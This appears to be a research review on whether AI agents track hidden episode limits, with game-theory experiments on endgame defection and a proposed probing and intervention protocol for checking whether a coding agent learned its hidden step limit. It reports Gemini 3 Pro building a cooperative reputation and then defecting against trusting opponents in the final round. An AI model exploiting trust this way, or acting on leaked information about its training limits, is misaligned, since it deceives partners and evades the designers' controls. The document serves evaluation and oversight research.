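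Some of the first-turn judgements were uninformative. In a simulated warehouse business, where half the cases were feasible, Opus and Sonnet both scored 33.3% on the first turn, the same as a model that gives the same answer every time. Over all turns, they scored 63% to 65%.

Besides underestimating how many tokens they still needed, the models were slow to recognise failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still answered "feasible" more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents usually overestimated working time instead, with 63% to 83% of forecasts too long, depending on the model. The time estimates may be based on human working times in the training text, while the token estimates may leave out the tokens spent on mistakes and repairs.

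BAGEN has limited relevance to hidden horizons because the prompt gave the model both its budget and its token use so far. The model only had to forecast how much more work the task needed, and so when it would choose to stop, without counting its tokens or inferring a limit.

As with answer length, a model's stated estimate can be much less accurate than a probe's estimate from its activations. Other kinds of self-knowledge show a similar gap. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on models' activations to predict whether a model needed a tool to answer a question. The classifiers were generally more accurate than the models' own reports, but they were trained on the correct answers, so they may have combined cues that the model itself never combines.

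Training can quickly improve the estimates a model states. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 794 examples from a box-pushing puzzle, and its accuracy at judging whether it could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. They conclude that the model already had this ability and only needed to learn the answer format. The starting accuracy gives this some support. Always answering "impossible" would have scored 50% on their balanced test, so many of the original answers were probably unusable. But 794 examples may also be enough to teach a model to judge these puzzles in a new way. Fitting a probe to the model before fine-tuning would help distinguish between these explanations.

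## Defection in the last round of repeated games

Repeated games let researchers infer from an agent's moves whether it expects the end, without asking it for an estimate. Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, often with these payoffs for each round:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting always earns 1 or 2 points more, but mutual defection leaves each player with 1 point instead of 3.

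### Known and uncertain endings

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player who defects now may face retaliation later. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a player who knows it is the last round gains by defecting. Pardo and colleagues' Hopper similarly gained by diving just before its time limit. If both players know which round is last, the same reasoning applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. This argument is called *backward induction*.

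A player who expects the opponent to reciprocate shouldn't go that far. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, the totals are:

always cooperate: 10 × 3 = 30

defect only in round 10: 9 × 3 + 5 = 32

defect in rounds 9 and 10: 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30

always defect: 5 + 9 × 1 = 14

The best plan in this ten-round game is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last. A sudden drop in cooperation in the last round is therefore a better sign that a player is tracking the end than constant defection is.

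Now suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ, which means a constant hazard of 1 − δ. The players never know that a round is the last, so backward induction has nowhere to start. Whether cooperation can last depends on δ. The harshest threat is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. Against a player who makes this threat, the expected totals are

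keep cooperating: 3 / (1 − δ)

defect now: 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which gives δ ≥ 1/2. With these payoffs, players can sustain cooperation only if the chance of the game ending after each round is at most 50%.

### Models that know the length

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) analysed 7,668 ten-round games played by 25 models. The games were versions of the prisoner's dilemma and similar dilemmas. The prompt stated the total number of rounds and listed all earlier moves.

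Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and stayed above 54% through round 9, but it never cooperated in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round.

Opus 4.6 had started near 100%, so its rate also fell a long way, but this may have little to do with the end of the game. The newest models played only against fixed strategies, some of which always defect. Over all rounds, Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the opponent had defected. If 59% of its opponents cooperated in round 9, these two rates alone would produce

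0.59 × 92.8% + 0.41 × 4.5% ≈ 57%

in round 10, with no endgame effect at all. Gemini's drop is different. One of the fixed strategies always cooperates, so Gemini must have defected in round 10 against opponents that had never defected.

Affonso compares Gemini's play to a strategy from economic theory, in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it at the end. Gemini's written reasons fit this strategy, with frequent references to trust and reputation through round 9 and then a switch to the language of defection. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not apply backward induction here. The newest models played each opponent only once per game, and the smallest samples were 56 games. A rate of 57% from 56 games has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap between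 Opus and Gemini.

A gradual decline in cooperation is harder to interpret than a sudden drop. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had groups of three agents play a ten-round *public goods game* and told them its length. Each agent could keep 10 points or put them into a pot, which the experimenters multiplied and divided equally. Cooperation collapsed by the final rounds for all three models tested, but it had been falling since early in the game, especially when the prompts were in Vietnamese. An agent that sees others keep their points has a reason to stop contributing even if the end is far away. Without a version of the game that hides its length, it's difficult to tell how much of the decline happened because the agents knew the end was near.

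### Models that don't know the length

The corrected version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* describes the opposite condition, in which seven models saw the round number but not the total of 15. With the payoffs above, they cooperated in 94.5% of moves in the first two rounds, 89.4% in rounds 9 and 10, and 89.5% in rounds 11 to 15.

In the uncorrected records, cooperation fell to 76%. Most of that apparent decline came from one model, Kimi K2. It often used up its token limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. A researcher who didn't read the raw answers could easily have mistaken the decline for an endgame effect.

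GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash took part in both experiments. They cooperated only 6.3% and 8.3% of the time in Affonso's, so they must have cooperated more often in the audit, where the average was near 90%. Hiding the game's length may have contributed, but the audit also let the players exchange messages before every move and used different opponents. Either could have raised cooperation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of hiding the length.

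Late behaviour is hard to measure in games that can end early. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* also hides the game's length and shows the period number, but its games end as soon as a player attacks. Only the most peaceful pairs reach period 10, so a low attack rate there may reflect which pairs are left.

### Why the test needs a positive control

The audit had no condition in which the models knew the length, so its steady cooperation is only weak evidence that they didn't recognise the last round. Some of them might have cooperated in a last round they knew about. Affonso's results show how much this depends on the model:

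| Model | Cooperation when told there are ten rounds | What no change in the last round would suggest if the length were hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Above 54% through round 9, then 0% | It probably did not recognise the last round |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.9% in round 10 | Little, because it often cooperates in a known last round |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% in every round | Little, because it has almost no cooperation to lose |

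Steady cooperation when the number of rounds is hidden is informative only if the same model defects when told the number. The condition that reveals the number is the positive control. Both conditions should use the same payoffs, opponents and messages, and differ only in whether the prompt states the number of rounds.

Researchers can't take this control from an earlier model in the same family. In Affonso's data, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell among OpenAI's small models from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Training with a hidden horizon could also change how readily an agent cooperates, so the control has to be run on the agent after that training.

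### Stated chances of ending

In several experiments, researchers tell models how likely the game is to end instead of when it will end. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared games of fixed length with games whose continuation probability gives the same average length. They tested six models and compared the results with those of an earlier experiment with people. The table gives the share of cooperative moves.

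| What the players knew | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 round | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Continues with probability 0 | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| Exactly 2 rounds | 10.1% | 21.4% |
| Continues with probability 0.5 | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| Continues with probability 0.75 | 37.6% | 37.8% |

The first two rows describe the same game, since a game that continues with probability 0 always lasts one round. People treated them alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned continuation. Almost all of this difference came from Claude 3.5, which went from 37.5% to 100%, and Claude 3.7, which went from 25% to 62.5%. The other four models changed by less than 10 points each, in different directions.

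The models also didn't respond to a higher chance of continuing. The payoffs in this experiment were 100, 65, 35 and 10, so players can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least

(100 − 65) / (100 − 35) ≈ 0.54

A continuation probability of 0.5 is just below this threshold and 0.75 is well above it. People cooperated about 10 points more at 0.75 than at 0.5, while the models' average hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models respond to whether the game might continue but not to how likely it is to continue.

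That conclusion doesn't hold for every model. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs and told the models the chance that the match would end after each round.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

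Gemini's cooperation collapsed when each round had a 75% chance of being the last, which is past the 50% threshold above which theory predicts defection. Matches at that setting last 1.33 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves are first moves, made before the player has seen the opponent act. The collapse therefore wasn't mainly a reaction to hostile opponents. GPT-4o-mini cooperated more than ever and was eliminated from the tournament, partly because of Gemini's defections.

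Payne and Alloui-Cros also examined the reasons the models wrote before their moves. Two other language models read about 3,200 of these and marked whether each mentioned the remaining rounds or the chance of the game ending. In the 75% tournament, Gemini mentioned one or both in 146 of the 148 cases where those two models agreed, and it cooperated in only one of those 146. In the 25% tournament, it cooperated 62.5% of the time when it mentioned either and 81.6% when it didn't. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning influences the decision. It may, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because the situations that prompt a model to mention the end may also be ones in which it would defect anyway.

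An agent can also mention that a game is likely to end without any visible effect on its behaviour. In one of the 75% games, GPT-4o-mini noted the high chance of ending and then decided to cooperate to build trust. An auditor who searches an agent's reasoning for talk of deadlines would flag this case, although the agent showed no sign of an endgame effect.

#### What a weak suspicion does to behaviour

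The 50% threshold limits what the game can detect. If an agent suspects that each round has a 30% chance of being the last, cooperating with a reciprocating opponent is still its best choice, and a test based on defection would miss the suspicion. Researchers can make the game more sensitive by changing the payoffs. If mutual defection earns 2.5 points instead of 1, the threshold for δ becomes

(5 − 3) / (5 − 2.5) = 0.8

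and defection pays once the chance of ending exceeds 20%.

Real models don't follow these thresholds exactly, as GPT-4o-mini shows. Before testing a model with a hidden horizon, it would be safer to measure how it responds when told different chances that the game is about to end, such as 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. If cooperation falls only at 70%, steady cooperation in the hidden condition rules out little more than a strong expectation that the game is about to end.

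### Recalling game theory or tracking rounds

Models are trained on a great deal of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that defects in round 10 may be repeating a textbook answer. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue against pure memorisation, since the random endings and unfamiliar opponents in their tournaments meant that no known strategy was sure to win. Their argument is reasonable for strategy in general but less convincing for how models respond to the horizon. "Defect if the game will probably end soon" is itself standard advice, and a model could apply it just by reading the stated chance that the game will end. If that chance is constant, the model doesn't need to count rounds either.

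Gemini 3 Pro may have learned the rule "defect in the last round" from training text, but to apply it only in round 10 of Affonso's games, it had to compare the current round with the total. Recall therefore can't fully explain its behaviour. Both numbers were available from the prompt, so this is good evidence that Gemini used them, but not that it could have worked out the game's length if the prompt had hidden it.

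A model might also defect in round 10 of a game whose length it doesn't know, because it has learned that such games often last ten rounds. The audit found no sign of this, since average cooperation was the same in rounds 9 and 10 as in rounds 11 to 15. A more direct test would be to tell copies of the same model, with identical histories, that the game lasts 7, 10 or 13 rounds. A model that tracks the stated end should defect in the last round of each game, while one that relies on a typical length should defect around round 10 even when told there are 13.

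Changing the story would also help. Affonso labelled the moves with neutral letters, but a model could still recognise the familiar payoffs. A scenario in which two coding agents decide each round whether to share a test server or monopolise it could have the same incentives without looking like a textbook problem.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) presents the best evidence that a model can respond to the type of horizon without responding to the round. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a public goods game with four players and ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. A player therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each token contributed, and contributing in the last round brought no future benefit.

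The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a known length. Smaller models and models without instruction tuning contributed about the same in both cases. But when the prompt identified the last round, the large model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the tested randomness settings. People's contributions in the same game fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round.

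Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of cooperation associated with the type of game and don't reason backwards from its end. In a separate test, the large model contributed more when told that the other players contributed more, so it wasn't simply ignoring the prompt. Teo suggests that Gemini's last-round defection may be an ability that appears only in more capable models.

Concealing the horizon by changing the description from "ten rounds" to "an unknown number of rounds" is not a sufficient control. The large Qwen model would cooperate more under the second description, and a researcher might mistakenly conclude that it had been tracking the end under the first. Comparing the last round with the one before it avoids this mistake. But the absence of a drop is weak evidence about what the model represents, because Qwen may have encoded that the round was the last and contributed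 anyway. A probe for the round number and the stated total could help check this.

Players can also learn about the end from experience. In experiments with people, the first defection tends to move to earlier rounds as players complete more games of the same length. *SODE* (2026) looks for this in groups of five language-model agents that play one ten-round match after another. It records the round of the first defection in each match, or 11 if no one defects. A shift from round 10 to 9 and then 8 would look like learned backward induction, and recall of training text alone wouldn't explain the gradual change. However, the agents also see how often players cooperated and defected in earlier matches, and they might defect sooner just because those counts make other players look less trustworthy. Giving some agents the same counts but varying the lengths of their matches would separate the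 two explanations.

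## Testing whether a horizon was successfully hidden

An agent can know that an episode is about to end and carry on as usual, so steady behaviour alone doesn't show that the horizon was hidden. A fuller test also involves examining the agent's internal representations. Suppose a company wants to know whether it has hidden the horizon from a coding agent that it trains to fix software issues. Before each episode, the environment draws a random step limit, based on a 0.01 chance of ending after each step and capped at 300 steps. The prompt doesn't mention a limit. The agent can also end the episode itself by submitting its work.

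No published study appears to have run such a test on an agent trained with a hidden horizon. The closest is the work by Merzouk and colleagues on answer length, where the model determines when the answer ends. But researchers have used most of the necessary methods separately, and the company could combine them. It would first look for leaked information about the true limit, then for the agent's own estimate of the limit, which may be wrong. Next, it would change that estimate to see whether the agent acts differently. Finally, it would measure the agent's behaviour without interference.

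### Predicting the limit from step 50

To test for leakage, the company records the agent's activations after 50 steps in every episode that is still running. It trains a probe to predict from these activations how many steps remain until the limit, and scores the probe on held-out episodes. Then it shuffles the limits among the same episodes, trains and scores a new probe, and repeats this a thousand times. If the first probe scores better than nearly all the probes trained on shuffled limits, the activations contain information about the true limit.

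Comparing episodes only at step 50 removes elapsed time as an explanation. A perfect step counter would read 50 in all of them, so it couldn't help the probe distinguish a limit of 60 from a limit of 250. Without a leak, the expected remaining time is about 92 steps in every episode, and the best constant guess, 69 steps, is off by 61 steps on average.

Another option is to keep all the steps and subtract what the step number predicts. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) did this with a probe for how strongly a recent plan showed in an agent's activations. The probe had an R² of 0.85 on new tasks, compared with 0.58 for the step number alone, and it explained 57% of the variance the step number left unexplained. This method uses more of the data, but it requires modelling the step number's effect correctly. Comparing episodes at a single step avoids that problem, and the company can repeat the test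 at steps 10, 25 and 100.

#### Episodes that the agent ends itself

The probe's label is the time left until the limit that the environment drew, even if the agent submits first. A probe could predict when the agent will stop even if the limit never leaked, because agents' activations contain a lot of information about their future. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a decoder rarely recovered the exact length of an agent's path from its activations but reliably came close. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained linear probes that predicted better than chance, up to about 25 steps ahead, whether a coding agent's program would pass its tests.

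The comparison excludes episodes that the agent ended before step 50. This doesn't cause false positives, because without a leak the agent's decision to submit can't depend on the limit. If there is a leak, agents with little time left may submit before step 50, and excluding them would make the leak harder to detect. This is another reason to run the test at earlier steps too.

#### Limits that depend on the task

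The random draw also makes the limit independent of the task's difficulty. Without that independence, a probe could do well just by identifying the task. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, for example, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate had an AUC of 0.945 across all the runs of one group of coding agents. Its AUC was 0.5, which is chance, when it had to distinguish failed from successful runs of the same task by the same model.

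If a designer gives harder tasks longer limits, the task reveals something about the limit, and this should count as a leak. Shuffling limits across all episodes would detect it. Shuffling them only among episodes of the same task would show whether the limit also leaks in another way, such as through a configuration file that contains it.

A designer can close most of these routes by not drawing the limit in advance. If the environment decides at random after each step whether to end the episode, nothing at step 50 can reveal when it will end, unless the agent can predict the random numbers. The agent could still have learned about the cap of 300, or have a wrong estimate, so the rest of the test would be worth running.

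### How powerful the probe should be

Researchers who study language have argued for years about what can be inferred about a network from a probe's accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these random labels. A probe can succeed at this *control task* only by memorising which label belongs to which word. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*.

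| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the network probe is much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo itself represents parts of speech.

The equivalent for the coding agent would be to give each software issue a random limit and use it for all episodes of that issue. A probe could learn these limits by recognising the issue. Splitting the data by issue prevents this.

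*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of this literature, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it's less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. It also describes the argument that researchers should use the most powerful probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain.

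That argument is right for the leakage test. If a probe predicts a random limit on held-out episodes, information about the limit must have reached the agent, because no amount of computation can recover a random limit from the agent's work. The usual worry that a powerful probe computes the answer itself from weak cues therefore doesn't apply, and the company should try nonlinear probes as well as linear ones. To avoid finding a leak by luck, it should compare the best score among all its probes and layers with the best score in each shuffled run.

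A powerful probe is much less suitable for finding out what the agent expects. It could combine a step count and a cap that the agent represents separately, producing an estimate of the steps left that the agent never formed. A linear probe can do this too if the estimate is just the cap minus the count, so the company also needs to test whether the agent uses the estimate.

### Reading an estimate that may be wrong

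Even if the agent doesn't know the true limit, it may still expect the episode to end at a particular time, perhaps because it was trained earlier with a shorter cap. The company doesn't know what the agent expects, so it can't train a probe on this expectation directly. It can instead train the probe on episodes where it tells the agent how much time is left, then apply the probe to episodes where the limit is hidden. For smaller networks, it could train the probe on agents like those of Pardo and colleagues, which receive the remaining time as an input.

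For the coding agent, the company can cut recorded runs at random steps, add a message such as "30 steps remain", and save the activations as the agent starts its next action. The company should draw the number at random, independently of the step where it cuts the run, so that a linear probe trained to predict the number can't improve its predictions by counting steps.

The probe might only learn to decode the printed number, as the probes that Merzouk and colleagues trained on counting tasks probably did. Varying the message can reveal whether this has happened. The table shows what the probe should output if each message appears at step 90.

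| Message | Reading if the probe tracks the expected time left | Reading if it copies the printed number |
|---|---|---|
| "30 steps remain" | 30 | 30 |
| "This run stops at step 120" | 30 | 120 |
| "You have used three quarters of your steps" | 30 | Unclear |
| "The last agent had 30 steps left" | Same as with no message | 30 |

The company should train the probe on some of these wordings and score it on the others.

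Most of the messages will be false, because the number drawn is unrelated to the real limit. This helps because, if the messages were always true and the real limit had leaked, the probe might learn to read the leak instead of the agent's response to the message. With false messages, a probe for the agent's estimate should follow what the agent was told.

A still harder check uses an uncertain deadline. Suppose the agent is told that the run will stop at step 100 or step 200, with equal probability. At step 99, either 1 or 101 steps remain, so the expected number is 51. If the episode is still running at step 101, the agent can rule out the earlier deadline, and 99 steps remain. A reading that jumps from about 51 to 99 would be strong evidence that the agent has an estimate, because no new number in the text could explain the jump.

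Language models can track probabilities in a similar way. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six models long sequences of letters from simple random processes with hidden states. After each letter, they calculated the probability that an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state. Linear probes on the models' activations recovered these probabilities with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. Shuffling the probabilities reduced R² to almost zero. The text never stated the probabilities, so the probes can't have copied them from it.

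#### Applying the probe where the limit is hidden

A linear probe outputs a number for any activation, so a single reading of 60 steps left in an episode with a hidden horizon means little. How the reading changes during the episode is more informative. If it falls from 30 at step 10 to 10 at step 30, the agent may still expect an old cap of 40 steps. If it stays near 100, the agent may have learned that the episode has a constant chance of ending at each step, or it may have no estimate at all.

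To distinguish these two explanations, the company could train a second copy of the agent on episodes that have a 0.05 chance of ending at each step, so they last 20 steps on average. If the same probing procedure gives readings near 100 for one copy and near 20 for the other, the agents have probably learned how long episodes tend to last. If both copies give the same reading, that number probably comes from the probe.

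The reading could also track progress on the task, since an agent whose tests all pass will probably submit soon. The company should therefore compare episodes in which the same tests pass but the step number differs.

### Changing the estimate

A probe that passes all these checks doesn't show that the agent uses the estimate. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it and observing the effect. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from the activations of the language model BERT, removed the directions the classifier used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT could still identify the words in a sentence, which it had done with about 94% accuracy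 before they removed anything.

| Property | Accuracy of the probe | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy afterwards | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT evidently relied on the part of speech, because removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. It didn't rely on whether a word starts a phrase at this point in the network, although a probe could read that property well. Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations matter, but the evidence for this is weaker. Removing those relations meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. Removing any 738 dimensions leaves very little, and removing random ones was almost as destructive.

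Information about where a phrase starts mattered slightly more when the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict. Removing that information then lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. So a property that seems unused in one task may have some effect in another, which is a good reason to test the coding agent on hard issues as well as easy ones.

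To apply this to the agent, the company would repeatedly fit linear probes for remaining time and remove their directions until a new probe can no longer predict it. It would then resume runs from the same point and see what the agent does. Removing random directions is a necessary control but a weak one, because a random direction usually contains very little of the variation in the activations. A fairer comparison would remove directions that contain as much variation as the time directions but represent something else.

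#### Replacing one estimate with another

Substitution gives stronger evidence than removal, as Gurnee and colleagues found when they changed Haiku's character count. The company can average the activations from messages that state 5 steps left, do the same for 200, and add the difference between the averages to the activations in a hidden episode. This difference is a better guide than the probe's weights. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) point out that a classifier's weights also cancel noise, so they don't generally point along the difference between the groups' averages.

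Balcells and colleagues used a helpful control for this kind of intervention. Within the directions their probes had found, they replaced the model's probabilities with either the correct ones or unrelated ones. The model's predictions stayed about as good with the correct probabilities but became much worse with the unrelated ones. Similarly, replacing an agent's estimate of 80 steps with the same estimate from another run should change its behavior little, while replacing it with 5 should change it a lot. If both replacements change the agent's behavior equally, the intervention itself is disturbing the agent.

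The company also has to intervene in the right place. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied models completing rhyming couplets. In the largest models of three families, linear probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Replacing the activations there redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts with Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which relied instead on activations at the last word of the first line. An agent could similarly keep using the activations at the token where a limit first appeared, even if a probe can read the limit later in the text. The company should therefore try intervening at several tokens and layers, including all of them at once.

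A single direction may also not work in every episode. On 25 reasoning tasks, Mehrafarin and Konstas told Llama-3.1-8B to answer directly and raised its average accuracy from 46% to 85% by turning its activations towards a separate direction for each question. When they averaged these directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. They used the correct answers to build the directions, so their comparison isn't quite like the one for remaining time. But their result is a reason to check whether an estimate of time left has a different direction in each kind of task before concluding that the agent doesn't use it.

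#### What to measure

Before running the intervention, the company should decide which changes would count as an effect of the estimate:

- **Stopping:** whether the agent submits its work within the next ten steps.
- **Risk-taking:** whether it makes large changes without testing them, or overwrites files without a backup.
- **Thoroughness:** how many tests it runs and how many of the relevant files it reads before submitting.

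An estimate of 5 remaining steps should make the agent submit sooner and test less. The effect on risk-taking is harder to predict, because the agent might either try a large, risky fix or settle for a small, safe one.

Intervening in the middle layers is best, since a change near the output could just make the word "submit" more likely. The evidence is also stronger if the agent hurries a lot at 5 steps, a little at 20 and not at all at 80, because a gradual response is harder to explain as general disruption.

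### Testing behaviour without intervening

The behavioural tests use the same measures without altering the activations. One test again compares episodes at step 50, when about 10% have a limit within the next ten steps and about 37% have a limit more than 100 steps away. If the limit is hidden, agents in both groups should be equally likely to run a test, take a risk or submit at step 51. All of these episodes reach step 51, so the comparison doesn't favour runs that last longer.

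A wrong estimate would not produce a difference between these groups, because it is unrelated to the real limit. To detect a wrong estimate, the company can compare episodes with similar progress and check whether the agent becomes more likely to submit as the step number rises. It should also compare copies of the agent trained under different limits, because growing context and habits of brevity can have the same effect as an expected deadline.

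As in the repeated games, the test needs a positive control, so the company should also run the same agent while telling it how many steps remain. To separate the effect of the number from the effect of a reminder, the company should state a small number in some of these runs and a large one in others, much as Cognition raised Devin's stated budget.

The positive control also helps the company choose suitable tasks, meaning ones where an agent with ten steps left clearly behaves differently from an agent with 100.

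### Reading the results together

Probes and behavioural tests can agree or disagree, which gives four combinations.

| Probes | Behaviour | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Find a leak or an estimate | Changes as the real or expected end approaches | The agent probably acts on a horizon estimate, if changing the estimate also changes its behaviour |
| Find a leak or an estimate | Stays the same | The agent could use the information but doesn't appear to in these tasks |
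| Find nothing | Changes as the real or expected end approaches | The probes missed something, or the change has another cause |
| Find nothing | Stays the same | The hiding probably worked in these conditions, if the positive controls succeeded |

**Both positive.** The remedy depends on which probe succeeded. If the true limit is readable at step 50, the company needs to find and close the leak. If only the wrong estimate is readable, there may be no leak. For example, the estimate might fall to zero around step 40 in every episode, whatever the real limit. The company would then have hidden the limit but still have an agent that rushes. More training on long episodes might correct the estimate, but searching the environment for clocks would not help.

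Without the intervention, progress on the task could explain both results even if they are positive. An agent that has almost finished may submit soon and also have activations that resemble those of an agent with little time left.

**A positive result from the probes alone** wouldn't be surprising. Belinkov describes an experiment in which models encoded a property that was of no use for the task they had learned. If the probes can read the true limit, the horizon isn't hidden, even if the agent behaves perfectly. The leak could matter later if further training rewards the agent for using the information, or if a new task makes the end more important. A designer who wants to rule out endgame effects in such cases should still remove the leak. There is less reason to worry if the probes find only the agent's estimate of the limit and changing that estimate has no effect, even on hard tasks.

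**Only the behavioural test is positive.** Suppose agents with a limit at step 55 act differently at step 51 from agents with a limit at step 200. Because the company assigned the limits at random, either information about the limit reached the agents and the probes missed it, or the difference arose by chance. If the agent instead hurries at the same step in every episode, the cause could be an estimate of the limit that the probes missed, or one of the other reasons for stopping early. The company would need the copies trained under different limits to tell which.

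**Both negative.** How much this combination says depends on how likely the tests were to detect a leak. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 30% chance of one. The tests would find it 80% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time. After a negative result, the chance of a leak is

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 8%

If the tests would find a leak only 30% of the time, the same result lowers the chance to just 24%.

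### How the test can miss something

#### Too few episodes

A company that records 10,000 episodes may have far fewer to work with at step 50. In the data of Silva and colleagues, 12,183 of 22,714 coding runs, or 54%, lasted at least 50 steps. In the worked example, the random limit would also end about 40% of episodes by then. If the company's agent worked at a similar pace, the number left would be

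10,000 × 0.54 × 0.605 ≈ 3,200

With 3,200 held-out predictions, the company would reliably detect a correlation between the predicted and real limits of about 2.8/√3,200, or 0.05. But a probe with many weights also fits noise. If a leak explains a share s of the variance in the limits, and an ordinary linear regression with d weights learns from n episodes, the expected correlation is roughly

r = s / √(s + (1 − s) × d / (n − d))

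The models Silva and colleagues studied have 2,048 numbers in each activation vector. If the company trains on four fifths of the episodes at a time, n is about 2,560, and r reaches 0.05 only if the leak explains about 10% of the variance. Compressing the activations to 50 dimensions would lower the required share to about 1%, if those dimensions still contain the leak. Penalising large weights would also help.

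A rare leak could easily fall between these two figures. A log file that reveals the exact limit in one episode out of 50 would explain about 2% of the variance. The full regression would probably miss this leak, but the compressed one might detect it. The company can check by planting such a leak in some test runs and seeing whether its probes detect it.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* is a useful example of how to report negative results. Using probes on one coding model, the researchers found no significant difference between successful and failed runs of the same task. The probes' average AUC was 0.513, and the researchers calculated that they could rule out values of about 0.554 or more, but not a small effect such as 0.53. To confirm that the probes worked, they added a feature that contained the answer, and the AUC rose to 1.

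Behavioural tests also need many episodes. Of the 3,200 episodes at step 50, only about 300 have a limit within the next ten steps. If agents normally run a test on 40% of steps, the company could reliably detect a difference in that rate between these episodes and those with more than 100 steps left only if it were at least about 9 percentage points.

#### Codes that a linear probe can't read

A linear probe could miss an estimate that the agent represents as a position on a curve, as Haiku does with character count, or as a few broad categories such as "plenty" and "almost none". Training classifiers for ranges of remaining time and comparing the average activations for each range would help find such estimates.

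More flexible probes don't always solve the problem. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used small nonlinear networks to predict a language model's later hidden states from its earlier ones. The results didn't settle how far ahead the model plans, but a different statistical method found structure in the same model. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

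The agent might also track something other than steps. Belinkov notes that researchers have to choose a property before they can probe for it. If the agent tracks how many tokens are left in its context window, a probe for steps could do badly even though the agent represents roughly when it will run out of room. The company should therefore also run the test for tokens and seconds, wherever those can end an episode.

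#### Clocks outside the network

The agent may keep its time estimate in a file and read it only when needed, so that the estimate is absent from its activations at step 50. The company can give a separate language model everything the agent could have read by step 50, including files, logs and messages from the harness, and ask it to predict the limit. Comparing that model's score on real and shuffled limits would show whether the environment reveals the limit, even if this agent hasn't inferred it.

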